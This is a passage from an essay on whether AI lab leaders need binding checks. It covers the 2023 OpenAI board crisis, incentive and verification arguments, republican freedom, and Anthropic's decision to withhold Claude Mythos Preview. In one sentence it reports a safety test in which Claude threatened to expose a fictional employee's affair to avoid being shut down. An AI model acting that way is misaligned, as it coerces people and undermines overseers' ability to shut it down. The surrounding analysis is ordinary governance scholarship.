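The new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Two board members, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2023). Both had joined under the agreement that brought Altman back, so it would have been awkward for them to conclude that his return was a mistake. But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

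WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024:

- The board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- The cause was a breakdown of trust. The directors had not acted out of worry about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told its investors, customers and partners.
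- The board's public statement accurately described its reasons.
- The board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.
- The directors had expected to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company.

The directors had said publicly that Altman was not consistently candid, and WilmerHale concluded that this was their real reason for firing him. But the summary does not say whether he had misled them. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the summary also did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

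OpenAI released only a summary of the lawyers' findings, so outsiders had to rely on the new board's account of why the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but had not needed to. OpenAI said the lawyers had briefed Taylor and Summers several times on their progress and conclusions. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), the lawyers also submitted a report, which OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI announced the findings and Altman's return to the board on the same day.

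The finding that product safety was not the cause and the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo could both be true, since a director can stop trusting what a chief executive says about safety reviews without believing that a particular model is dangerous. The former directors testified that they had removed Altman over his lack of honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. If so, the November 2023 firing tested whether the board could remove a leader it did not trust. OpenAI's board has never tried to remove one for insisting on releasing a model it considered unsafe.

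### Was the power missing, or badly used?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, told WIRED, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." He thought that if the board was powerless, it was probably good that people now knew. Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank in Brussels, concluded in the same article that only governments can say no to investors.

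On a podcast that came up at the 2026 trial, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure of its own. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, he clarified that the board had technically fired him, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. This fits the distinction between formal and effective power, since the board could end his employment but could not make anyone else accept the decision.

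Others think the directors had real power and wasted it. Governance experts who spoke to Fortune (2023) that week criticised how OpenAI was governed, whether or not the decision itself was right. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested people the directors might speak to, but he did not know of them discussing whether to do so. According to *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post about the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, the directors had also counted on Murati's support but felt unable to reveal that she was their main source. She and the staff demanded a fuller explanation but did not get one.

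The board might also have tried something milder first. The blog post *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* presented the choice as firing Altman or letting him take control. A commenter found this implausible, pointing out that a boss who disagrees with an employee has options besides sacking them on the spot or letting them do whatever they like. OpenAI's directors could, for example, have ordered an outside investigation or required written approval for major releases.

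A slower process could have given Altman time to organise. Sutskever feared this, and Altman had already tried to remove directors. Secrecy helped the board dismiss Altman, but it also meant that the board had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, or lined up a successor who would stand by the decision. Better preparation would probably have reduced the number of signatures, particularly if Murati had defended the board publicly. But it would not have changed Microsoft's ability to hire the staff, or the staff's financial reasons to want stability.

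I think the answer depends mostly on how many employees would have stayed if they had seen the evidence, which nobody knows. If most would have stayed, OpenAI mainly needed more experienced directors and a better process. If most would have left anyway, even a more skilled board would have failed, and a working check would need some power over the people and money that brought Altman back.

A more favourable reading is that the reversal was a form of accountability. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said Altman returned because of pressure from employees who believed it was the right thing. Four directors had made a major decision without consulting the people who knew the company best. Nobody outside the board could vote them out, but employees forced them to reconsider by threatening to leave.

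This argument has some merit, since directors can be wrong and a board that answers to nobody has the same defect as an unchecked chief executive. But the employees judged the decision without having seen most of the evidence for it, and both they and Microsoft stood to lose money if the company collapsed. McCauley testified that she had understood OpenAI's structure as a way to resist pressure from investors. Altman had offered the board's power to fire him as a reason for the public not to depend on him. The reversal made the board accountable to staff and investors, but it did not make Altman accountable to the public, which had no say in his return.

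### What one case can show

The events of 2023 show that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is not enough by itself, but a single case cannot establish how often such dismissals fail. Someone who began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely would, after one failure, lower their estimate of the chance that the next dismissal would hold only from one in two to one in three. The 2023 board also acted in a hurry and could not explain itself, so Ord's "couldn't" is too strong if it means that no OpenAI board could ever have succeeded.

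Some of the conditions that defeated this check are now stronger. OpenAI was worth $27 billion when Altman spoke to Chang and $852 billion by the end of the 2026 trial, according to KTVU, so employees and investors with equity have far more to lose from a crisis. But directors now know that they need evidence they can show, a successor and a plan for the staff. After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. A hotline could help with the second premise if its reports reach directors without passing through the chief executive.

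The power to dismiss a chief executive can also influence their behavior when no one uses it. In the invented example, the chance of permanent removal was 0.21. A chief executive who cared only about personal gains and losses would still avoid misconduct if the gain were less than about a fifth of the loss from permanent removal. Even a failed dismissal is unpleasant. Altman lost his board seat for almost four months and faced an investigation. Directors can also use the threat of dismissal to insist on information or a delay, and outsiders may never hear about it. Shareholders cannot make the same threat at a company whose founder controls the votes.

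But the threat of dismissal also gives a chief executive a reason to keep directors uninformed or replace them with friendlier ones, and it gives investors a reason to demand advance notice. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, Satya Nadella said Microsoft would never again let itself be surprised in that way. Advance notice could prevent another chaotic dismissal, but it would also give a chief executive's allies time to stop a justified one.

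How much the threat of dismissal restrains Altman now depends on whether he believes the board would carry it out. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal and wrote that the new directors were putting OpenAI under more pressure to deliver returns to investors. A board with those priorities might well replace a chief executive for spending too much, but would be less likely to do so for releasing a profitable model too soon.

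## Why good intentions may not be enough

Someone can believe that the leaders of AI labs mean what they say and still want binding checks on them. Commercial pressure may lead a sincere person to break a promise. Outsiders may be unable to tell who is sincere. Some philosophers hold that people who depend on another person's goodwill are unfree, even if that goodwill never fails. These arguments have different weak points and call for different remedies. For example, a large enough fine might counteract commercial pressure, but it would not give the public any say over what an AI lab does.

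### The pressure of money

The argument from incentives has four premises:

1. When leaders decide whether to keep a safety promise, they consider what it costs the company.
2. As the company grows, keeping the promise costs more.
3. The leaders' own attachment to the promise does not grow as fast.
4. Nobody else can impose a penalty that makes up the difference.

If all four are true, leaders will sooner or later break a promise that they made honestly, without having become any greedier.

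Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, came to a similar view from experience. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had joined OpenAI's board with cautious optimism about its structure, but now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to start building a system of regulation. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, from the new board, rejected their account in the same magazine a few days later. Directors who lose a fight for control may also prefer to blame the structure rather than their own tactics. But economists had already described how such pressure could work, so the claim about profit does not rest only on Toner and McCauley's testimony.

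Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, called the process "amoral drift". A public company gradually stops caring about the harm it does to others, even if most of its owners do care. In their example, a company can make $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or make $100 and cause none. The clean option is better for society, because the dirty one is worth only $90 once the damage is subtracted. Each shareholder puts some weight λ, between 0 and 1, on damage to other people, and votes for the clean option if

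100 > 150 − 60λ

which requires a weight above five-sixths. Suppose that most shareholders care this much and the board intends to stay clean. A buyer who cares only about money can still take the company over. With invented figures for the bid, the takeover works like this:

1. Investors expect the company to stay clean, so all its shares together are worth $100.
2. The buyer offers a price that values the company at $120, and will pay it to anyone who sells, whether or not the bid succeeds. If it does succeed, the buyer will force the remaining shareholders out at a price that values the company at $110.
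3. Each shareholder compares the outcomes. If the bid fails, those who sold got the $120 price and can buy their shares back at the $100 price. If it succeeds, they got the $120 price instead of the $110 price. Selling is better in both cases.
4. Conscience does not change the answer. Among thousands of shareholders, one person's decision almost never determines the result, so nobody feels responsible for it.
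5. Everyone sells. The buyer switches the company to the dirty option and makes $150 from something that cost $120.

The same shareholders would have rejected the dirty option in a vote, because voters consider what would happen if their own vote were decisive. Directors who see such a bid coming can prevent it and keep their seats by choosing the dirty option themselves, which raises the company's value to $150 and leaves the buyer nothing to gain.

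No buyer has a similar reason to clean up a dirty company. Someone who paid $150 for the company and then ran it cleanly would get back only $100. Each person who cares about pollution would rather somebody else took the loss.

Hart and Zingales acknowledged that American law has closed off much of this route. Delaware courts have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies also have "poison pills", which let the board dilute a hostile buyer's stake, so the buyer in effect has to win a shareholder vote first. They therefore thought the drift might be less serious than it once was. But they expected some of it to continue because many directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

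A hostile takeover is even less likely at Anthropic, where someone who bought every Class A share would still not control the vote or the board. If commercial pressure is changing what Anthropic does, most of that pressure must come from something other than the threat of a takeover.

### Staff and suppliers who own a stake

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that AI companies protected themselves against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary investors, but gave large stakes in their future profits to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders".

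Technology companies that both invest in an AI lab and supply its servers have more leverage than ordinary shareholders because the lab can't operate without them, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Anthropic's investors also include large technology companies, such as Google and Amazon.

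Startups pay in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. This form of pay also changes what employees want. Suppose a company is considering a release that has an even chance of tripling its value or ruining it. An employee who receives only a salary gains nothing if the release succeeds and loses a job if it fails. An employee who also holds $4 million in shares might well support the release, because it would raise the expected value of those shares to $6 million. AI researchers also have less reason than most to fear losing their jobs, since other companies are eager to hire them. At OpenAI, the valuation at which employees could sell shares rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, according to the chapter.

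The chapter presents its account of Altman's return in 2023 as speculation. Owning shares also does not make someone indifferent to safety, and researchers have given up future pay by resigning from AI labs over safety. But the theory can still hold if some employees don't put money first, as long as the company fears losing enough of those who do.

The chapter described staff who could rarely sell their shares, but Anthropic has since listed on a stock exchange. Employees who can sell their shares depend less on the company's future, which could make them more willing to accept a costly delay. But a public share price also shows everyone how much investors think a delay has cost.

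One remedy is to change how staff are paid. A company could give them more shares after three years if it met safety goals and avoided accidents. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measured it would have great influence over everyone's pay, and some dangers might appear long after the three years. A company could instead sell unusual kinds of debt and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers without giving them shares. One proposed bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would pay a low rate of interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. It would be difficult to find enough lenders who would accept a poor return for the sake of the mission. The chapter concludes that people who take the dangers of AI seriously should not leave them to private arrangements.

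### A pledge that becomes too expensive

A leader can break a pledge without any change of character. Suppose a leader values keeping a safety pledge at 10, in units that measure everything the leader cares about. At first, keeping the pledge means giving up only 2, because the company has few customers and loses little from a delay. Later the company is much larger, and keeping the pledge means giving up 40. The leader now breaks it, despite still valuing it at 10 as sincerely as before.

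A penalty of 50 for breaking the pledge would change the decision back. The leader would save 40 by breaking it but lose 60, made up of the penalty and the value of the pledge itself. In general, using the symbols from the earlier inequality and writing v for the value the leader places on the pledge, the leader keeps it if

v + p × L > G

To deter the leader, a penalty of 50 must have a chance p above 0.6 of being imposed. That is unlikely if the people who can impose it would also profit from the breach. Directors who own shares, or staff whose savings depend on the company's value, might prefer to forgive the breach. If they would impose the penalty only one time in five, the expected penalty falls to 10, and the leader breaks the pledge again.

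| Situation | Cost of keeping the pledge | Expected cost of breaking it | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, no penalty | 2 | 10 | Keeps it |
| Large company, no penalty | 40 | 10 | Breaks it |
| Large company, certain penalty of 50 | 40 | 60 | Keeps it |
| Large company, penalty of 50 imposed one time in five | 40 | 20 | Breaks it |

Altman said in September 2026 that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). If he was sincere, he values safety highly. But a listener cannot tell from this whether he values it more than what OpenAI would lose next year from a delay, and Altman may not know either.

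The best objection to this argument is that its third premise may be false for AI. The advances that make a model more profitable can also make it more dangerous, so a leader who cares about the danger should value a safety pledge more as the company grows. If the pledge's value to the leader rose from 10 to 60 while its cost rose to 40, the leader would keep it even with no penalty for breaking it. A rich founder who controls the votes also has less to fear from investors than an ordinary chief executive.

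Competitors make it harder for such a leader to keep the pledge, but the usual explanation, price competition, is not the reason. Hart and Zingales showed that price competition need not drive out good conduct. Suppose a company can make 100 units at $6 each by a dirty method that does $250 of damage in total, or at $8 each by a clean method. If the market price is above $8, going clean reduces profit by $200, so a shareholder will vote for it only if they count each dollar of damage as more than 80 cents of lost profit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean method would lose money, and the company would do better to close than to go clean. Closing would give up only $100 of profit from the dirty method, rather than $200, so a shareholder would vote for it if they counted each dollar of damage as more than 40 cents.

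Hart and Zingales noted that this result ignores managers and workers, who may want the company to survive above all else. The result also changes when there are only a few competitors. If one of two companies goes clean and its costs rise as a result, the other may take the whole market and do even more damage. The first company's owners then have to decide whether it is acceptable to cause harm that a competitor would cause anyway, a question Hart and Zingales left open.

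An AI lab leader who is very worried about dangerous AI may break a safety pledge because of that worry, reasoning that the technology is better in their hands than in a less careful competitor's. In this case, keeping the pledge becomes less valuable just as the danger grows. The leader may be right, but if every lab reasons this way about the others, none will keep its pledge. Competition also limits what a penalty can achieve, because penalizing a single lab might only send its customers to competitors that had made no pledge.

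Even a leader who would never give in to pressure will leave one day. Suppose a leader's pledge has a 10% chance of lapsing each year, because a new leader takes over or the current one changes their mind. The pledge then has about a 59% chance of lasting five years (0.9⁵) and about a 35% chance of lasting ten (0.9¹⁰). If five labs each made such a pledge and the pledges lapsed independently, the chance that all five would last five years would be only about 7%.

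These figures assume that the pledge depends entirely on the person in charge. If it survived half of all leadership changes, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years. A binding check can also lapse, since legislatures repeal laws and shareholders amend charters, but a new chief executive could not cancel it alone.

### Telling who is sincere

The argument from verification allows that some leaders would keep their promises at any price:

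1. Leaders who would put safety first, and leaders who only want to appear to, both have reasons to promise safety.
2. Outsiders mostly see what leaders say and what their companies choose to publish.
3. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell the two apart.
4. Trusting the wrong leader could cause severe and lasting harm.

If these premises are true, the public should want checks that would work even if the leader turned out to be insincere.

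Dario Amodei's calls for regulation could come from a leader who wants to protect the public or from one who wants to burden smaller competitors. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people at a few companies making the decisions about AI, and gave this as one reason he had always favoured regulation (Fortune, 2025). *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, told readers not to believe him and said he was conveniently asking for the kind of regulation Anthropic could afford.

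Disclosing bad news does not prove that a lab's leaders can be trusted. Anthropic has made public that, in an extreme test, its model Claude threatened to expose a fictional employee's affair unless he stopped it from being shut down. A company that only wanted to look safe might have kept this quiet. But according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, some people in Silicon Valley think Amodei exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. On that view, publishing a frightening test result is a form of advertising. Amodei replied to the accusation of "safety theater" that some of what Anthropic says "just can be verified now", while the rest depends on the future. That is a fair answer about predictions and test results, but nobody can check in advance what he would do under pressure he has not yet faced.

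A leader's public commitment to safety can be weak evidence of what they would do. Suppose that half of all lab leaders would put safety first, and that 95% of them say so in public, but so do 90% of the others. Hearing a leader say it should then raise an outsider's confidence in that leader only from 50% to 51%. The same applies to humble remarks. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that no one person should be trusted. In September 2026 he said that the world was right to be afraid of AI but urged people to trust technology companies to handle the risks, according to The News International's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says world is 'right to be afraid'* (2026). A careful leader might say either thing, but so might a careless one who had thought about what the audience wanted to hear.

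One objection is that outsiders can judge leaders by their sacrifices instead of their words. Suppose that 60% of sincere leaders would hold back a profitable model for six months, but only 10% of insincere ones would. Seeing a leader do this should raise an outsider's confidence that the leader is sincere from 50% to 86%. Real leaders have made sacrifices. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to start a company that they said would take a safer approach, and Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

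Such actions are evidence of sincerity, but they distinguish sincere leaders from insincere ones only if the insincere would expect to lose more than they gain by taking them. Leaving OpenAI in 2021 was a risk for Anthropic's co-founders, yet it eventually made them so rich that they would still be billionaires after giving away everything they have promised. A sacrifice also shows only what someone was willing to give up at the time, when the stakes may have been much smaller. And an outsider who is 86% confident in a leader still has a one-in-seven chance of trusting the wrong person, which is a large risk if the result could be a catastrophe.

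In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave, with no aim except his own interest. He did not believe that most people are knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He argued that concern for honour restrains individuals but has much less effect on people acting as a group, because each can count on the approval of his own side. Similarly, if the staff of an AI lab all believe in its mission, a leader who breaks a promise to the public might find that everyone at work thinks it was the right decision.

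Defending the proposed Constitution of the United States in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), James Madison wrote that if angels governed men, no controls on government would be necessary. Since they do not, he wanted to divide power among several offices and give each holder both the means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that "ambition" would "counteract ambition." By this standard, a director whose fortune depends on the chief executive's success is a poor check, however honest the director is. Madison called these devices "auxiliary precautions" that supplemented the main control, the government's dependence on the people. The public does not elect the leaders of AI labs, so labs would have to rely on such precautions alone.

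Rules that assume bad intentions may make people feel distrusted and behave worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt obliged to arrive on time apparently came to see lateness as something they could pay for. A lab's leaders might likewise treat a modest fine for skipping a safety test as the price of skipping it.

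This is a good reason to avoid small penalties, but a weaker reason to avoid a power to stop a release, since a lab can't pay to get around a refusal. If the public wrongly treats an honest leader as a knave, the leader has to put up with audits and delays, and customers may have to wait for useful products. But wrongly trusting a knave may harm people who never dealt with the company.

A leader's sincerity might also matter less than both sides assume. In May 2026 the media executive Barry Diller said that "trust is irrelevant" because AI is unpredictable, which is different from saying that its developers are dishonest. A well-meaning leader can release a harmful model because nobody foresaw what it would do. But boards and regulators face the same unpredictability, so it does not show that they would make better forecasts than the leader. It does support giving somebody the power to halt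 a system quickly after a surprise, and making sure that this person has less reason than the developer to hope that the surprise is harmless.

### Depending on someone's goodwill

Suppose that outsiders could somehow be certain that a leader was sincere and would never give in to commercial pressure. Some people would still object to how much power that leader had. Their argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which has nothing to do with the American party:

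1. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere seriously in the other's life, if the other has no control over how they use it.
2. Domination is wrong even when the powerful person is kind.
3. Leaders of AI labs can make decisions that seriously affect the public, and the public has no control over those decisions.
4. Good intentions affect how leaders use this power, but do not give the public any control over it.

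It follows that good intentions alone cannot make the power acceptable.

The philosopher Philip Pettit set out the modern version of this view in *Republicanism* (1997). He thought that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still plainly unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and nobody would stop him. The slave has to watch the master's moods and stay in favour. Freedom must therefore mean more than nobody getting in your way. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but could withdraw his permission.

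Amodei has come close to accepting the third premise. When Anderson Cooper asked on *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading AI companies, and that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". In an essay the month before, he had listed AI companies themselves among the risks of AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned that a company could use its products to "brainwash" its users, who may number in the hundreds of millions, and said that the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

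Amodei deserves credit for admitting this, but doing so does not reduce his power. A kind master who agrees that slavery is wrong is still a master until the slave can leave. People can refuse to use Claude or ChatGPT, but they cannot opt out of an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, or of a labour market that the models have changed.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turned Pettit's idea into a test for real institutions. The test is whether the people affected by a decision have "contestatory control", a practical ability to challenge, review and override it. Rost applied this test and five others to six ways of governing AI, including US medical device regulation, the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of frontier labs, and rated each one strong, adequate, strained or failing on each test. Rost included the voluntary commitments,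 though they might seem an easy target, because they were what actually governed the most capable systems.

One of the six cases shows that the problem does not depend on advanced technology. Some American courts use a statistical program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Defendants cannot inspect the program or contest its inputs, and can challenge its use only through a general appeal, so Rost rated the arrangement as strained on non-domination. Ordinary law could fix this by giving defendants a right to challenge the score. AI labs' voluntary commitments give the people they affect even less recourse. Under the Joint Commitment, for example, a member of the public has no right to appeal or overturn a decision to release a model.

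Across the six cases, Rost found that arrangements fell short on non-domination more consistently than on having some outside means of correcting or halting the AI. This is more a hypothesis than a result, because Rost devised the framework and gave all the ratings alone, and another analyst might have rated borderline cases differently. The sample also cannot show whether governance gets weaker because the AI is more capable or because labs wrote weak commitments for themselves. If the second explanation is right, better rules could solve much of the problem.

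Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, have argued against Pettit that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, a slave is unfree because real masters very probably will interfere. If a leader is almost certain never to harm anyone, people lose almost no freedom by being in that leader's power, and Pettit's worry is mostly about the bare possibility of harm. Everyone lives with such possibilities. For example, a person's neighbours could always band together against them, but we don't usually say that this makes the person unfree.

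Pettit replied that if freedom depended only on the probability of interference, people could make themselves free by flattering those in power. A slave who charmed his master into leaving him alone would count as freer, though he seems to be adapting to a lack of freedom. Similarly, a government that stopped criticising an AI company to keep access to its models might keep that access, but it would hardly be more independent.

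This reply is persuasive about relationships in which one side has to please the other. It is less clearly persuasive about a distant company whose leaders have never heard of most of the people they affect, because those people don't spend their time watching the leaders' moods or flattering them. Someone who cares only about preventing harm could reasonably set Pettit's argument aside and rely on the arguments about incentives and verification, which concern how likely harm is.

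A structural check can restrain a leader while leaving the public as powerless as before. If a private trust could veto every release, the chief executive would lose the final say, but the public could not remove the trustees. A regulator would also have great power over other people's lives. Pettit argues that citizens must be able to contest what government officials do, through elections, courts and public hearings. An AI regulator that worked in secret and answered only to a president would fail this test, even if it were very good at stopping dangerous models. A regulator accountable to its citizens would pass the test for them, but not for people in other countries, who would be affected by the same models and have no vote.

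## The case for leaving leaders discretion

A regulator who can stop a release also has discretion, and may use it badly. People who would rather leave the decision to the heads of AI labs therefore only need to believe that rules and outside controllers would do worse, not that those leaders are unusually good.

### Rules for situations nobody foresaw

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties must do in every possible situation. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because some events are hard to foresee and others are hard to describe in terms a court could apply. Someone still has to decide what happens in the situations a contract leaves out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called the right to make these decisions a residual right of control, and argued that owning an asset means having this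 right. If a factory's supply contract covers ordinary orders but not rush orders, the factory's owner decides whether to run an extra shift to fill one.

AI safety rules have similar gaps. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and decided not to sell it to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that this decision did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's recently rewritten rules for handling dangerous models. Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* said the footnote could mean either that the policy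 had failed to hold back a dangerous model or that the danger was of a specific kind the policy was not meant to cover. On both readings, people used their own judgement to restrict the model when the written rules did not require it.

Legislators have the same difficulty. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, identified risky models by the amount of computing used to train them. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts that critics called this the wrong measure of risk.

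But incompleteness only shows that somebody must have the residual right, not that it should be the chief executive. In Grossman and Hart's model, control should go to the party whose investment matters most, since people invest less if someone else can later take the benefit. The model covers two firms that trade with each other and leaves out third parties whom their decisions might harm. A lab's leaders could keep most of the residual rights while someone else held the right to halt a release. That person would not need a list of every danger written years in advance. Incompleteness is therefore a much stronger argument against a detailed rulebook than against a veto.

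### What people inside the company know

Whoever holds a veto has to know when to use it, and the people best placed to know work at the lab. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company published its findings. An outsider who knew only the earlier models would not have been prepared for what the staff saw. Anthropic had asked its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

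But knowing more does not make someone's aims better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed chief executive makes good decisions for the board only if both want the same thing. Insiders also overlook things. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic later reported that using the model had revealed problems in the company's safety processes.

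People outside a lab can also learn about its models. Anthropic gave outside testers, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview and used their results in its risk assessment. An outside controller could have the same access by right instead of by invitation, but would also need staff who could understand what they found.

### The hidden costs of control

Even a well-informed controller might do harm by making people behave worse. The day-care fine that doubled lateness is one example, but a laboratory experiment isolates the effect of control more cleanly. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired volunteers as agent and principal. The agent had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one given up. An agent who cared only about their own points would give nothing.

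Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum contribution or leave the amount up to the agent. Each agent stated in advance what they would give in each case. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group.

| Minimum available | Average given if left free | Average given if controlled | Principals who left the agent free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 74% |
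| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 52% |

Imposing a minimum of 5 cut the principal's average earnings by about half, from 50.2 points to 24.4. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 helped the principal because it forced more out of selfish agents than it lost from generous ones.

In *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles built a wider argument on findings like these. He argued that penalties and conscience interact, whereas Hume's advice to design institutions as if everyone were a knave assumes that they work independently. In Bowles's account, people can take a penalty as a sign that those in charge distrust them, or that the matter is a transaction in which conscience has no place. In 2001 Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, and docked the pay of firefighters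 who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as in the year before.

If a checklist became compulsory, a lab leader who now delays models out of concern might do only what it requires. I find this the most interesting argument for discretion, because it applies even to leaders who would never cheat. But it is weaker than it first appears, because the experiment measured average generosity, and a public worried about catastrophe should care more about the worst lab than the average one. Even the minimum of 5 stopped any agent from giving nothing.

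Agents also gave more when the minimum of 10 was part of the experiment's rules than when their own principal chose to impose it. In a similar experiment by other researchers, a minimum no longer discouraged agents from giving when the principal and agent had an informal agreement and the minimum applied to both. A safety law covering every lab would be more like these arrangements than like a boss singling out one worker.

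Bowles did not conclude that governments should give up penalties. In 2002 Ireland put a small tax on plastic shopping bags after a publicity campaign about litter, and bag use fell by 94% within weeks. The tax seems to have reinforced the campaign's moral message instead of replacing it. By the same logic, an AI law would do least damage to leaders' motives if its supporters presented it as a standard that responsible labs already meet.

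### Character where the rules run out

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are written in general terms, so someone has to correct them in cases the lawmaker did not foresee. Doing this well takes good character as well as knowledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw Mythos Preview as such a case. Anthropic had the means to break into much of the world's software and could in theory have used them. "Great power was on offer, and that power was refused," he wrote in *Claude Mythos The System Card*.

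This example is weaker evidence than Mowshowitz suggests. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime, so Anthropic's leaders had strong reasons not to do it whatever their character. Selling the model widely was legal and would have brought in money, so the decision not to do that is a better test of their character.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, instead of releasing it generally, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

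Anthropic's sacrifice was real but probably smaller than it looked. Providing free use costs a company less than the list price of that use. Anthropic also may not have been able to serve many more customers, since Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that demand was straining its computing capacity that April. Only nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model but hands risky requests to a weaker one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. The release did not break Anthropic's word, since the company had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards, but it does mean that Anthropic postponed the income from the model instead of giving it up.

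Anthropic also gained publicity and a close relationship with some of the world's largest software buyers. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was justified. Anthropic said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and Willison confirmed from OpenBSD's public records that the fix changed code of that age, so the danger was not invented for marketing.

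When Anthropic made the decision, no regulator could have required it. Just Security pointed out that enforcement of the European Union's rules for general-purpose models would not begin until August 2026, and that those rules do not specify how much a company must reduce a risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure but do not let officials halt a release.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asked why, if Mythos was so dangerous, Anthropic had released Fable at all and then fought a government that was doing what it claimed to want. A possible answer is that Anthropic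 wanted public rules and got an improvised order. But the episode also shows that Anthropic's leaders set the limits of their own restraint.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

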